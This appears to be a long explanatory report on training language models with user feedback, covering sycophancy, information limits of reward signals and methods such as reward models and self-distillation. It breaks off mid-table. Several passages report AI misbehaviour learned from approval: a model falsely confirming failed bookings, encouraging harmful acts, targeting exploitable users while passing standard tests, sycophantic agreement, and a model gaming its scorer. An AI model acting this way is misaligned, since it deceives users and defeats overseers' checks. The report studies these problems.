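Users' approval therefore affected the update twice, first as a reward during training and then as a reason to release the result. If users prefer agreement, both signals are biased towards it, so the live test can't independently check the training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives figures or separates the effect of the thumbs reward from the other changes, so it's unclear how much harm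 the ratings did on their own.

#### Experiments with agreeable answers

Controlled experiments can test whether people prefer an assistant that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, with about 800 participants each. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong, then read an answer that sided with either that person or the Reddit users. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly told to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

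In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the agreeable answers 9% higher on average, and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. After the live conversations, those with the agreeable model were more convinced that they had been right in the conflict, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so they don't seem to have recognised the flattery.

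Users' preference for agreement is modest. In the live experiment, the agreeable model's average quality rating was 0.46 points higher than the critical model's, and the published uncertainty suggests that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points around their average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant with the agreeable model would give a higher rating than one with the critical model about 59% of the time. But training can turn a slight preference among users into a strong tendency for the model to agree, because each policy update makes agreement more probable.

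The experiment also didn't compare agreeable answers with honest ones that acknowledged both sides. The researchers told the critical model to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, even though they had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have disliked this model because it was unfair.

The version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), has three experiments and 2,405 participants. It also reports that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the earlier version, the models judged the poster not at fault in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the poster. Many assistants therefore agree too readily even before a developer adds any reward based on ratings.

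Sharma and colleagues found evidence of a similar preference in real users' ratings of Claude. Potentially distorting conversations, such as those in which the assistant confirmed a persecution story or wrote romantic messages for the user to send word for word, had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. That doesn't prove that users liked the distortion, because people who discuss relationships may rate more generously.

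Some users later regretted sending messages that the assistant had written for them. But most users who acted on false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed expressed no regret and still held those beliefs. Asking users for a rating later would therefore correct some of these errors and repeat others.

#### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns if a developer keeps training it to please its users, which none of these earlier studies shows. Testing this on real people could harm them, so the experiments used language models as users. Training started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In each round, the model answered requests, the simulated users gave it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training raised the probability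 of the answers they liked.

The model's behaviour changed within a few rounds:

- When a user wanted to book a ticket and the booking software returned an error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The user couldn't see the error. In other cases, the model tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When a user wanted encouragement to use drugs or commit a crime, the model learned to give it.
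- When a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the risks. Users who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and then rated the conversation more highly.
- When a user's question suggested a political opinion, the model learned to agree with it strongly, even if the opinion was extreme.

The false booking confirmations exploit the user's inability to check the result, as did the customer service failures that users gave thanks for. The confirmations also give the user false information, unlike the farewells that Meta's chatbot learned from hearts or the extra questions that Cursor's agent learned to ask.

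Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward harmful answers, and concede that the ones who went ahead with something harmful were unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how common such users are in real life. But they also tested a milder case, in which only 2% of the users who asked for emotional support would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage it in those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

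This is possible because the model sees text about the user before it answers. If a share $g$ of users can be exploited, the average reward is

$$J = (1-g)\,J_{\text{others}} + g\,J_{\text{exploitable}}.$$

If the text reveals which group a user belongs to, the model can increase the second term without reducing the first. A small $g$ makes the gain smaller and the relevant examples rarer, but the highest reward still comes from exploiting those users. Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the model's input usually contains no information about the person who will judge its answer.

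### What complaints can still teach

Users' feedback can still be useful despite these errors. After OpenAI withdrew the update, it still described thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Liu and colleagues likewise concluded that most negative feedback follows an unsatisfactory answer.

The reward model that Peng and colleagues built offers further support. On a difficult test of choosing a factual answer over a more attractive but incorrect one, their version with 8 billion weights scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues suggest that users often complain about long answers that are wrong. However, some of the labels reflected the labelling model's own opinion, so some of the improvement may not have come from users. The reward model also did worse than most of the conventional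 ones on a broader test, where it scored 86.0% and the best scored 95.1%.

Complaints become less reliable as a model improves, even if users don't change. Suppose users complain about 30% of bad answers and, through misunderstanding or personal taste, about 2% of good ones. If 60% of the answers are good, 91% of complaints are about bad answers. If 95% are good, only 44% are. Praise becomes more reliable, because a better model gives fewer bad answers that users might mistakenly praise. Complaints also can't reveal faults that users can't see, such as a booking that was never made.

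### Proposed safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to find out what the user could have known. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only if the user could check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. For a booking, the developer could check the database immediately or wait to see whether the customer cancels. Waiting also helps when users hide their dissatisfaction out of politeness, because someone who thanks the assistant for the wrong shoes may still return them.

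Someone has to overrule users who object to justified refusals, as the language model that found the 572 complaints did. This makes the feedback safer but less independent, since which complaints count then depends on the developer's idea of a proper refusal.

Sycophancy is harder to correct in this way because each answer may look reasonable on its own. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction but didn't explain how it would measure it. Return visits alone wouldn't be enough, since participants in the experiments on interpersonal conflicts were more willing to return to the agreeable model. Cheng and colleagues propose measuring how advice affects users' judgement and behaviour as well as how much they like it.

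OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let volunteers try some new models first, and to block a release over behavioural problems even when users' ratings are good. The last promise would have allowed OpenAI to stop the April update because of the testers' doubts.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards during training. Adding examples from safety datasets had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some situations. In the booking task, however, the model stopped falsely claiming success and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

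Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model scored no differently from the original, because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training, where those cues appear.

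## How much information a signal carries

Users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart on about one message in a thousand, while a model in pretraining gets a target at every token. Comparing such different signals requires a common unit. Information theory uses the *bit*, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss.

### Counting bits

Unexpected news is more informative than expected news. Learning that an event with probability $p$ has happened gives $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and about 10 bits for 1/1,000. The *entropy* of a signal is the average over all its possible values:

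$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A signal can't carry more information than this about anything, including the quality of an answer.

A heart gives about 10 bits when it arrives. Each of the other 999 messages gives only about 0.0014 bits, because the developer didn't expect a heart anyway. The average is

$$0.001 \times 9.97 + 0.999 \times 0.0014 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits per message},$$

so it takes almost 90 messages to collect one bit. A million ordinary messages carry about 11,000 bits. The training set in which Meta raised the share of hearts to 10% carries up to 0.47 bits per example, or about 470,000 in total. At the natural rate, however, that many hearts come from about 100 million messages.

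A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit of information about which is better. It carries the full bit when both answers are equally likely to be better and the judge is always right. If the judge is instead right 75% of the time, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain after the choice, so it provides only 0.19 bits.

A language model labeled 82% of the follow-up messages in the WildChat sample neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive, so each label carries about 0.74 bits on average. That is about 65 times as much information as whether an answer gets a heart, but only answers that get a follow-up have such a label.

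The label also discards most of what the user wrote. A language model's next-token loss can measure the information in those words, because it is the same quantity, $-\log p$, averaged over tokens. *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts this information at around 1 bit per token for typical training text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a higher estimate of about 3 bits once pretraining is well under way and the model can use the context. By its estimates, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 16 bits if the model treated all tokens as equally likely, and about 11 if it used only how common each token is. The table uses 1 to 3 bits per token.

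| Signal | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| Heart or no heart | 0.011 per message |
| Choice by a judge who is right 75% of the time | 0.19 per choice |
| Follow-up labelled neutral, negative or positive | 0.74 per follow-up |
| Choice by a judge who is always right | 1 per choice |
| "Label the y-axis", if it has five tokens | 5 to 15 per message |
| Example answer of 300 tokens | 300 to 900 per answer |

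### Bits about the wrong thing

A signal's usefulness depends on its *mutual information* with the quality of the answer, which is the signal's entropy minus the entropy that would remain if the quality were known. The limits above measure only entropy, which counts all variation in a signal, whatever the cause. For example, a user who chooses between thumbs-up and thumbs-down by flipping a fair coin produces a full bit of entropy per rating but gives the developer no information about quality.

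The simulated customers who thanked an agent for failed work illustrate the difference. With the approval rates from the earlier table and an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, approval has an entropy of 0.60 bits per conversation for retail tasks and 0.81 for airline tasks. But it carries only 0.14 bits about whether a retail task succeeded and 0.04 about an airline task, so approval is less informative for airline tasks even though it varies more. Approval is also more likely after a failed airline task than after a successful one, so a developer who trains on thanks as a sign of success will interpret the signal the wrong way round.

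Some of the information in a correction is also irrelevant. "Label the y-axis" carries 5 to 15 bits, but some of them only reflect the phrasing, since the user could have written "add a label to the y-axis". If the message identifies one of 32 equally likely faults, 5 bits are about the fault, which is still far more than a thumbs-down gives. A 300-token example answer carries hundreds of bits, but most of them reflect a choice among many equally good wordings.

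Counting bits can also show how little information a set of judgements contains. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, applies mutual information to rewards learned from people's choices, and points out that such a reward can express a lot about what people really want only if the set of choices is large. For example, contractors ranked answers for OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions. Nine answers have only $9!$ possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most $\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$ bits. Even if the contractors had ranked nine answers for each of the 33,000 prompts without mistakes, the whole set would contain about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. The reward model didn't have to learn everything about human taste from the rankings, though, because it started from a model pretrained on human writing.

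### One score for every word

The information in a score also has to reach the right part of the answer. Cursor's policy gradient, described earlier, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of an action. When the action is a written answer $y$, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the formula becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

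Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $y_t$, and the *advantage* $A(y)$ measures how much better or worse the answer was than expected. A common way to estimate it is to have the model write several answers to the same prompt and subtract their average reward from each answer's reward. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training raises or lowers the probabilities of good and bad tokens together.

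Suppose the user asks which month had the highest sales, and the model writes "Revenue peaked in March" when the correct answer is May. Only the last word is wrong, but the update also makes "Revenue" less likely.

For example, suppose the model starts with "Sales" or "Revenue" and ends with "May" or "March", choosing each at random with a probability of 1/2. It always writes "peaked in" between them, so the update has nothing to change there. The reward is 1 for May and 0 for March. The average is 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 for May and −0.5 for March. The push on a word is the advantage times the derivative of the chosen word's log-probability with respect to the score of the word being pushed. That derivative is 0.5 if the model chose the word being pushed and −0.5 if it chose the alternative.

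| Answer | Advantage | Push on "Sales" | Push on "May" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales peaked in May | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Sales peaked in March | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Revenue peaked in May | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Revenue peaked in March | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |

A single answer pushes the irrelevant word, "Sales", as hard as the important one, "May". Over many answers, the pushes on "May" add up while those on "Sales" mostly cancel. With $n$ answers, the average push on "Sales" is typically about $0.25/\sqrt{n}$, so after 100 answers it is about a tenth of the average push on "May".

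Longer answers need more averaging. If an answer contained 300 irrelevant choices like the first word, their combined effect would be about 17 times the size of the useful one ($\sqrt{300} \approx 17$), and averaging over 300 answers would make the two equal. This is harder with user feedback because users normally see one answer to a request and rate it at most once, so a developer has to average over different requests from different people.

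Averaging removes only accidental associations, so it couldn't have stopped Meta's chatbot from learning to say "bye".

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticised this method in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three attempts, including any wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", and contrasted it with how a person reviews a solution and decides which parts went well.

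He is right about any single attempt. Over many attempts, though, a wrong step that makes failure more likely will appear mostly in the failed ones, and the model will become less likely to repeat it. This takes many attempts, which is manageable when a program checks the answers but much less so when a person has to.

Karpathy also explained why developers don't grade every step. Each partial solution needs a score, and a language model that assigns those scores is easy to fool. In one training run he described, the rewards suddenly became perfect because the model being trained had started to write "dhdhdhdh", a string that the scoring model rated at 100%.

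Other methods try to assign credit without a judge for each step. *IAPO* (2026) uses mutual information to estimate how much each token contributes to a correct answer. *Information-Time Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the entropy of the model's next-token prediction to estimate which tokens carry the information. In the example, that would correctly skip "peaked in", where the model had no real choice. But the model was as uncertain about whether to write "Sales" or "Revenue" as it was about the month, so entropy alone can't show which choice mattered. *Turning replies into training signals* covers ways to get a separate advantage for each token from the user's next message.

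### About one bit per attempt

Thinking Machines derived a general limit on how much information a single score can carry. An *episode* is one attempt and its reward. The policy-gradient update from an episode is $G = S \cdot A$, where $S$ is the sum of the token gradients and $A$ is the advantage.

1. The model produces $S$ by writing the answer. Given the training so far, $S$ doesn't depend on the rule $R$ that determines the rewards.
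2. Anything new that the update reveals about $R$ must therefore come from $A$.
3. A number can't carry more information than its entropy, so $I(G;R) \le H(A)$, where $I$ is the mutual information given the training so far.

An advantage that can take two values carries at most 1 bit of information, and one that can take eight values carries at most 3 bits, however long the answer is. When a model is trained on example answers, by contrast, the amount of information grows with the number of tokens.

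A right-or-wrong signal carries at most one bit per attempt. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets about 0.08 bits per attempt, and one that always fails or always succeeds gets none, which is why Olmo 3's developers discarded problems the model already solved too often. In a game of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000, seeing the number gives about 10 bits, while being told only "right" or "wrong" gives about 0.011 bits on the first guess. A player who gets only "right" or "wrong" and never repeats a guess needs about 500 guesses on average. If the reply to a wrong guess is "too high" or "too low", about ten guesses are enough. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, reports that 60 training runs on memorising a random number showed the predicted gap between seeing the target and being told right or wrong.

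Longer tasks provide less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimated less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for reasoning models at the time, and less than 1 bit per million tokens for agents on tasks that take people more than an hour. Partial scores could raise the limit, but a reward stored as a 32-bit number may still give a model only a few useful bits.

Thinking Machines tested a consequence of the limit by training a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the run could supply no more than about 320,000 bits. The company therefore expected that a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, could hold everything the model learned while the original weights stayed fixed. The smallest standard adapter, with 3 million weights, performed as well as training the full model. This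 result fits the argument but doesn't test it precisely, because the adapter could hold many times 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines also notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. A method that also trains a model to predict what happens after its actions could learn more from each attempt.

#### Grading every token

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In the version that Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes, the student writes an answer and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of a token is then

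$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training makes the student less likely to produce tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does. The information per episode grows with the length of the answer. In one example, the student was given a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer was zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The highest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding tokens.

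Thinking Machines measured the benefit by training a model on maths with reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps, then using it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same level in under 10 steps, with roughly 50 to 100 times less computing. In another run, it approximately matched the teacher after training on 5,120 answers to a single maths problem.

The comparison leaves out the computing used to find the behaviour, because reinforcement learning had already produced the teacher. Shorter training answers and smaller batches also account for part of the reduction in computing. If the limit on information determined the speed of learning, grading answers thousands of tokens long should have reduced the number of steps by much more than a factor of ten.

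Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) later measured an even smaller gap in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained very small adapters on maths, either directly with reinforcement learning or by distillation from a model already trained with it. After the same number of steps, distillation achieved rewards only about 10% higher on average.

### When a few bits are enough

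Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming, which is hard to explain if only the number of bits matters. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, offers two explanations.

One advantage of a pass-or-fail signal is that all of its information concerns whether the task succeeded. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with task success. In support, the essay claims that repeatedly training a model on its own successful answers, with a target at every token, works less well than reinforcement learning, but it gives no data for this.

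A pretrained model can already do arithmetic and write a solution in steps, so the reward only has to make these skills more reliable. A few bits can be enough to select a skill the model has, but not enough for it to learn a language from scratch.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small the change to a model can be. They trained only 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Fixed matrices spread the effect of these numbers across a Qwen2.5 model with more than 7 billion weights. Training went through 7,500 school maths problems three times, with four attempts at each problem every time, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, far more than the 13 numbers could store.

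| Numbers changed | Reinforcement learning | Training on example answers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The size of the improvement is unclear. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but one of its tables lists 88.2%, taken from another study. If the higher figure is right, changing 13 numbers raised the score by about 3 percentage points instead of 15, and training on example answers lowered it. The result is more convincing on six maths benchmarks, where changing 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1. That is about two thirds of the gain from training every weight, which raised the average to 55.2. However, the 40.3 and 55.2 again come from the other study.

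Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its solutions longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers to perform as well as Qwen, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues think training on example answers did worse because such training can't separate useful features from incidental ones. However, the model hadn't written those examples itself, which could explain some of the difference.

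Zhu and colleagues found that a few thousand bits were enough for larger changes too. Their compressed adapter for maths was about 7,700 bits. Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, such adapters kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the models they learned from. That accuracy includes whatever the model could do before training. The original models were also trained with much larger adapters, so being able to store a skill in a few thousand bits doesn't necessarily mean the skill was easy to find.

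The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks developers choose, but improves their other abilities less than pretraining did. It also agrees that the limits on how much information a signal carries don't measure how valuable each bit is, since much of the text on the internet is hardly worth learning.

The argument that a few well-aimed bits can be enough is weaker for users' feedback. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, and hearts and thanks don't measure that. A few bits can then be enough to bring out a bad habit. In the simulated shop, some runs collapsed after learning from a few failures that got polite replies.

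## Turning replies into training signals

A user who replies "Label the y-axis" gives a developer more information than one who clicks thumbs-down, but training needs a score or a target text, and the reply is neither. The table shows four ways to convert this reply into a form that training can use.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Many answers, each with a label for the user's reaction | A score for any answer, even if nobody replied to it | It learns the errors in the labels |
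| Rewriting | The request, the chart without a label, and the complaint | A labelled chart to learn from | The new chart may suit only this user |
| Self-distillation | The same three items | A separate advantage for each token of the old script | The model may misread the reply |
| Written hint | A long task, and a note where the error happened | A correction to one step | Nobody finds the error, or the note is wrong |

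### A reward model trained on reactions

Clear reactions are rare, so it helps to have a model that predicts them for all the other answers. Peng and colleagues built such a reward model, WildReward, from WildChat conversations:

1. A language model sorted the follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.
2. The researchers relabelled some neutral messages as positive if the user had written a similar message with positive feedback within two turns. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%. They checked 20 cases, and 90% supported the assumption.
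3. The language model corrected complaints about justified refusals.
4. The researchers dropped the remaining neutral messages, leaving 186,000 examples with labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).
5. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights to predict the label from the conversation, the request and the answer.

The user's reaction supplies the label but isn't part of the input, so the finished model can score an answer that has no reply.

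The labels have an order but no natural spacing, since the step from 1 to 2 may matter more than the step from 3 to 4. WildReward therefore estimates three probabilities: that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its *ordinal loss* treats these as three yes-or-no questions:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k)+\big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(y>k)$ is 1 if the label is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, so estimates of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 give 2.4. This is the expected label, which treats the four levels as equally spaced.

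Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models on seven measures. The version with 8 billion weights came first on two, both of which test whether a model picks the correct answer. Training on real users' reactions didn't make it better than the best conventional model at predicting which answers other people prefer. It scored 62.5%, compared with 64.6% for the conventional model.

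WildReward's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than that of ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. The average gap between the two was 2.8 percentage points for WildReward and 8.8 for ArmoRM. WildReward's accuracy rose to 87% when the researchers kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, which were about half of the total. A developer could use the scores for those pairs and send the closer ones to a person.

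WildReward also ranked answers to different requests more consistently than the conventional models in a test on 948 held-out WildChat exchanges. However, the test labels came from nearly the same process as its training labels, which gives it an advantage.

The number of users mattered as well as the number of examples. With training sets of the same size, reward models did better when the data came from ten times as many users. One person's conversations probably cover similar topics and reflect the same tastes, so a hundred more from that person add less information than a hundred from new people.

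#### Using the scores for training

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 20,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair for DPO. The model wrote four answers per prompt before training in the offline version and eight during training in the online version, so the online pairs always came from the current model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use a language model to compare answers with those of a reference model.

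| Training | Average of six tests | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 33.1 | 55.7 |
| Offline, WildReward | 58.6 | 33.8 | 55.4 |
| Online, ArmoRM | 60.4 | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| Online, WildReward | 62.6 | 41.3 | 63.5 |

The researchers think offline training did little because the model changed while its training pairs stayed the same. The number of answers may also explain part of the gap, since the best and worst of eight answers tend to differ more than the best and worst of four. ArmoRM was one of the weaker reward models in the earlier comparison, so a stronger one might have matched WildReward.

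### Rewriting the answer

A score of 2.4 doesn't record that the chart needed a label. To keep that information, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the original request, the old answer and the complaint, and asked it to write a better answer. For comparison, it also wrote a new answer from the request alone. A reward model then judged the answers twice, once with the complaint in its input and once without.

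| Share of comparisons won | LMSYS, with complaint | LMSYS, without | WildChat, with complaint | WildChat, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite against the original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Fresh answer against the original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewrite against the fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

When the judge wasn't shown the complaint, it strongly preferred the fresh answers. One would expect this if complaints often add a wish that wasn't in the request. For example, a judge given only a request for a pasta recipe has no reason to prefer a vegan one.

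The rewrites didn't win even when the judge had the complaint, which is more surprising. This may be because the users had complained about much weaker models, mostly Vicuna-13B in LMSYS. GPT-4o-mini may have avoided many of those faults on its first attempt, while a rewrite could keep other weaknesses from the old draft.

#### Training on the rewrites

Liu and colleagues next trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per condition. The models learned to produce GPT-4o-mini's answer from the user's request, without the complaint. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while the questions in WildBench average about 500 tokens. The table gives the results for training on WildChat.

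| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three, the rewrites gave the best results on the short questions and the worst on the long ones, where they left Vicuna worse than before training. The LMSYS data produced the same pattern, except that on the short questions Mistral gained slightly less from rewrites than from fresh answers to random requests.

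Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The complaints may have taught the models things that help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or the rewrites may have taught the models to guess what the user wanted but hadn't said, which is useful when a request is vague and harmful when it is precise. The second explanation fits the judge's preferences, because a rewrite often includes something the request alone doesn't call for.

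Choosing requests that had drawn complaints didn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues write that this improved the short-question scores in three of four cases, but their published scores show an improvement in only two. They also tried training only on whether users had reacted positively or negatively, using a method called KTO that doesn't need pairs. This did worse than training on fresh answers on both tests. Most of the improvement in this study came from imitating a stronger model, which would have been possible without users' replies.

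#### Meta's version

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, also used complaints to rewrite answers but got better results. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which rewrote its own answers:

1. GPT-4o picked out messages in which users tried again and gave some feedback, about a quarter of all user messages by its count.
2. Llama revised the previous answer in response. Its instructions were to keep the length similar unless the user wanted more, and to stay within safety guidelines even if the user suggested otherwise.
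3. Llama also summarised each user's earlier messages as a *persona*, a list of up to five preferences such as "short answers".
4. A conventional reward model compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers discarded rewrites with a lower score. Further filters removed pairs that probably came from unclear requests.
5. DPO raised the probability of the rewrite relative to the original, with the persona in the prompt.

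The researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers in WildChat with new ones from Llama because they didn't want to train on ChatGPT's output. They kept the users' messages, so a complaint could refer to a fault that the new answer didn't have. For example, a request to label the y-axis would be no reason to revise Llama's chart if it already had that label.

The main comparison used a second Llama model, trained on new answers generated without the old answer or the complaint as input. OpenAI's o3 then judged each trained model's answers against ChatGPT's original answers, using a persona drawn from the user's past conversations.

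| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |

The complaints account for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point improvement in the first column and only 0.5 of 14.3 points on AlpacaEval. It makes sense that they matter more when the judge considers a particular user's preferences, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the procedure.

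In one analysis, training on rewrites raised the share of answers that o3 preferred by about 23 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. Jin and colleagues conclude that human interaction data are noisy and need quality control. But a conventional reward model did much of the filtering, and some of the gain may come from the judgements built into that model instead of from the users.

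Ten people also judged 50 answers each and preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. This confirms that training improved the model, but it doesn't show how much the complaints contributed, because the participants didn't compare that model with the one trained without complaints.

Jin and colleagues used a second method for requests without a complaint. Llama wrote 64 answers to each request, the reward model scored them with the user's persona in its input, and the best and worst answers were paired for DPO training. The trained model's answers beat ChatGPT's 51.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without personas in the scoring. On AlpacaEval, the two models scored 77.9 and 77.0, so most of the benefit on a general test again came from the conventional reward model.

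As with WildReward, having more users helped. Data from 1,268 people produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten people.

### Learning from the follow-up without a rewrite

Kleine Buening and colleagues skip the rewriting. They have the model reread its old answer with the user's reply available, and measure how its predictions change. For a context $x$ and an answer $y$ that drew a reply, the method works as follows:

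1. Calculate the probability of each token in the old answer as usual.
2. Add the reply to the prompt as a "future user message", with an instruction to use it as a guide.
3. Calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Use the difference between the logarithms as each token's advantage:

$$A=\log\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{context, reply, answer so far})-\log\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{context, answer so far}).$$

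5. Update the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in the ordinary prompt without the reply.

This is *self-distillation*. The formula has the same form as in distillation from a separate teacher, but the teacher is the same model with the reply in its prompt.

#### "YES or NO only"

In the paper's example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The assistant answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are made up to show how the calculation works.

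| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.47 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

The comma gets by far the largest penalty because the answer should have stopped there. Once the model has written "YES, water", it is likely to write "is" next with or without the reply, so that word gets almost no penalty. Lowering the comma's probability raises that of the alternatives, including ending the answer. A thumbs-down would have given all five tokens the same advantage, including the correct "YES".

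The method can also penalise an omission. The script for the sales chart has no token for the missing label, but adding "label the y-axis" to the prompt makes a labelling command more likely before the command that displays the chart. The display command becomes less likely at that point, so it gets a negative advantage.

If the reply is unrelated to the answer, the two probabilities should be nearly equal and the advantage close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested examples with Qwen3-8B. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout. When the user wanted the email in a formal tone, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages. Changes of subject sometimes produced weakly positive advantages, so the method may slightly reward an answer because the user moved on.

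#### Results on real conversations

The researchers trained on 14,000 real user conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. These conversations yielded about 50,000 examples, each with a context, an answer and the user's reply.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Following exact instructions | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
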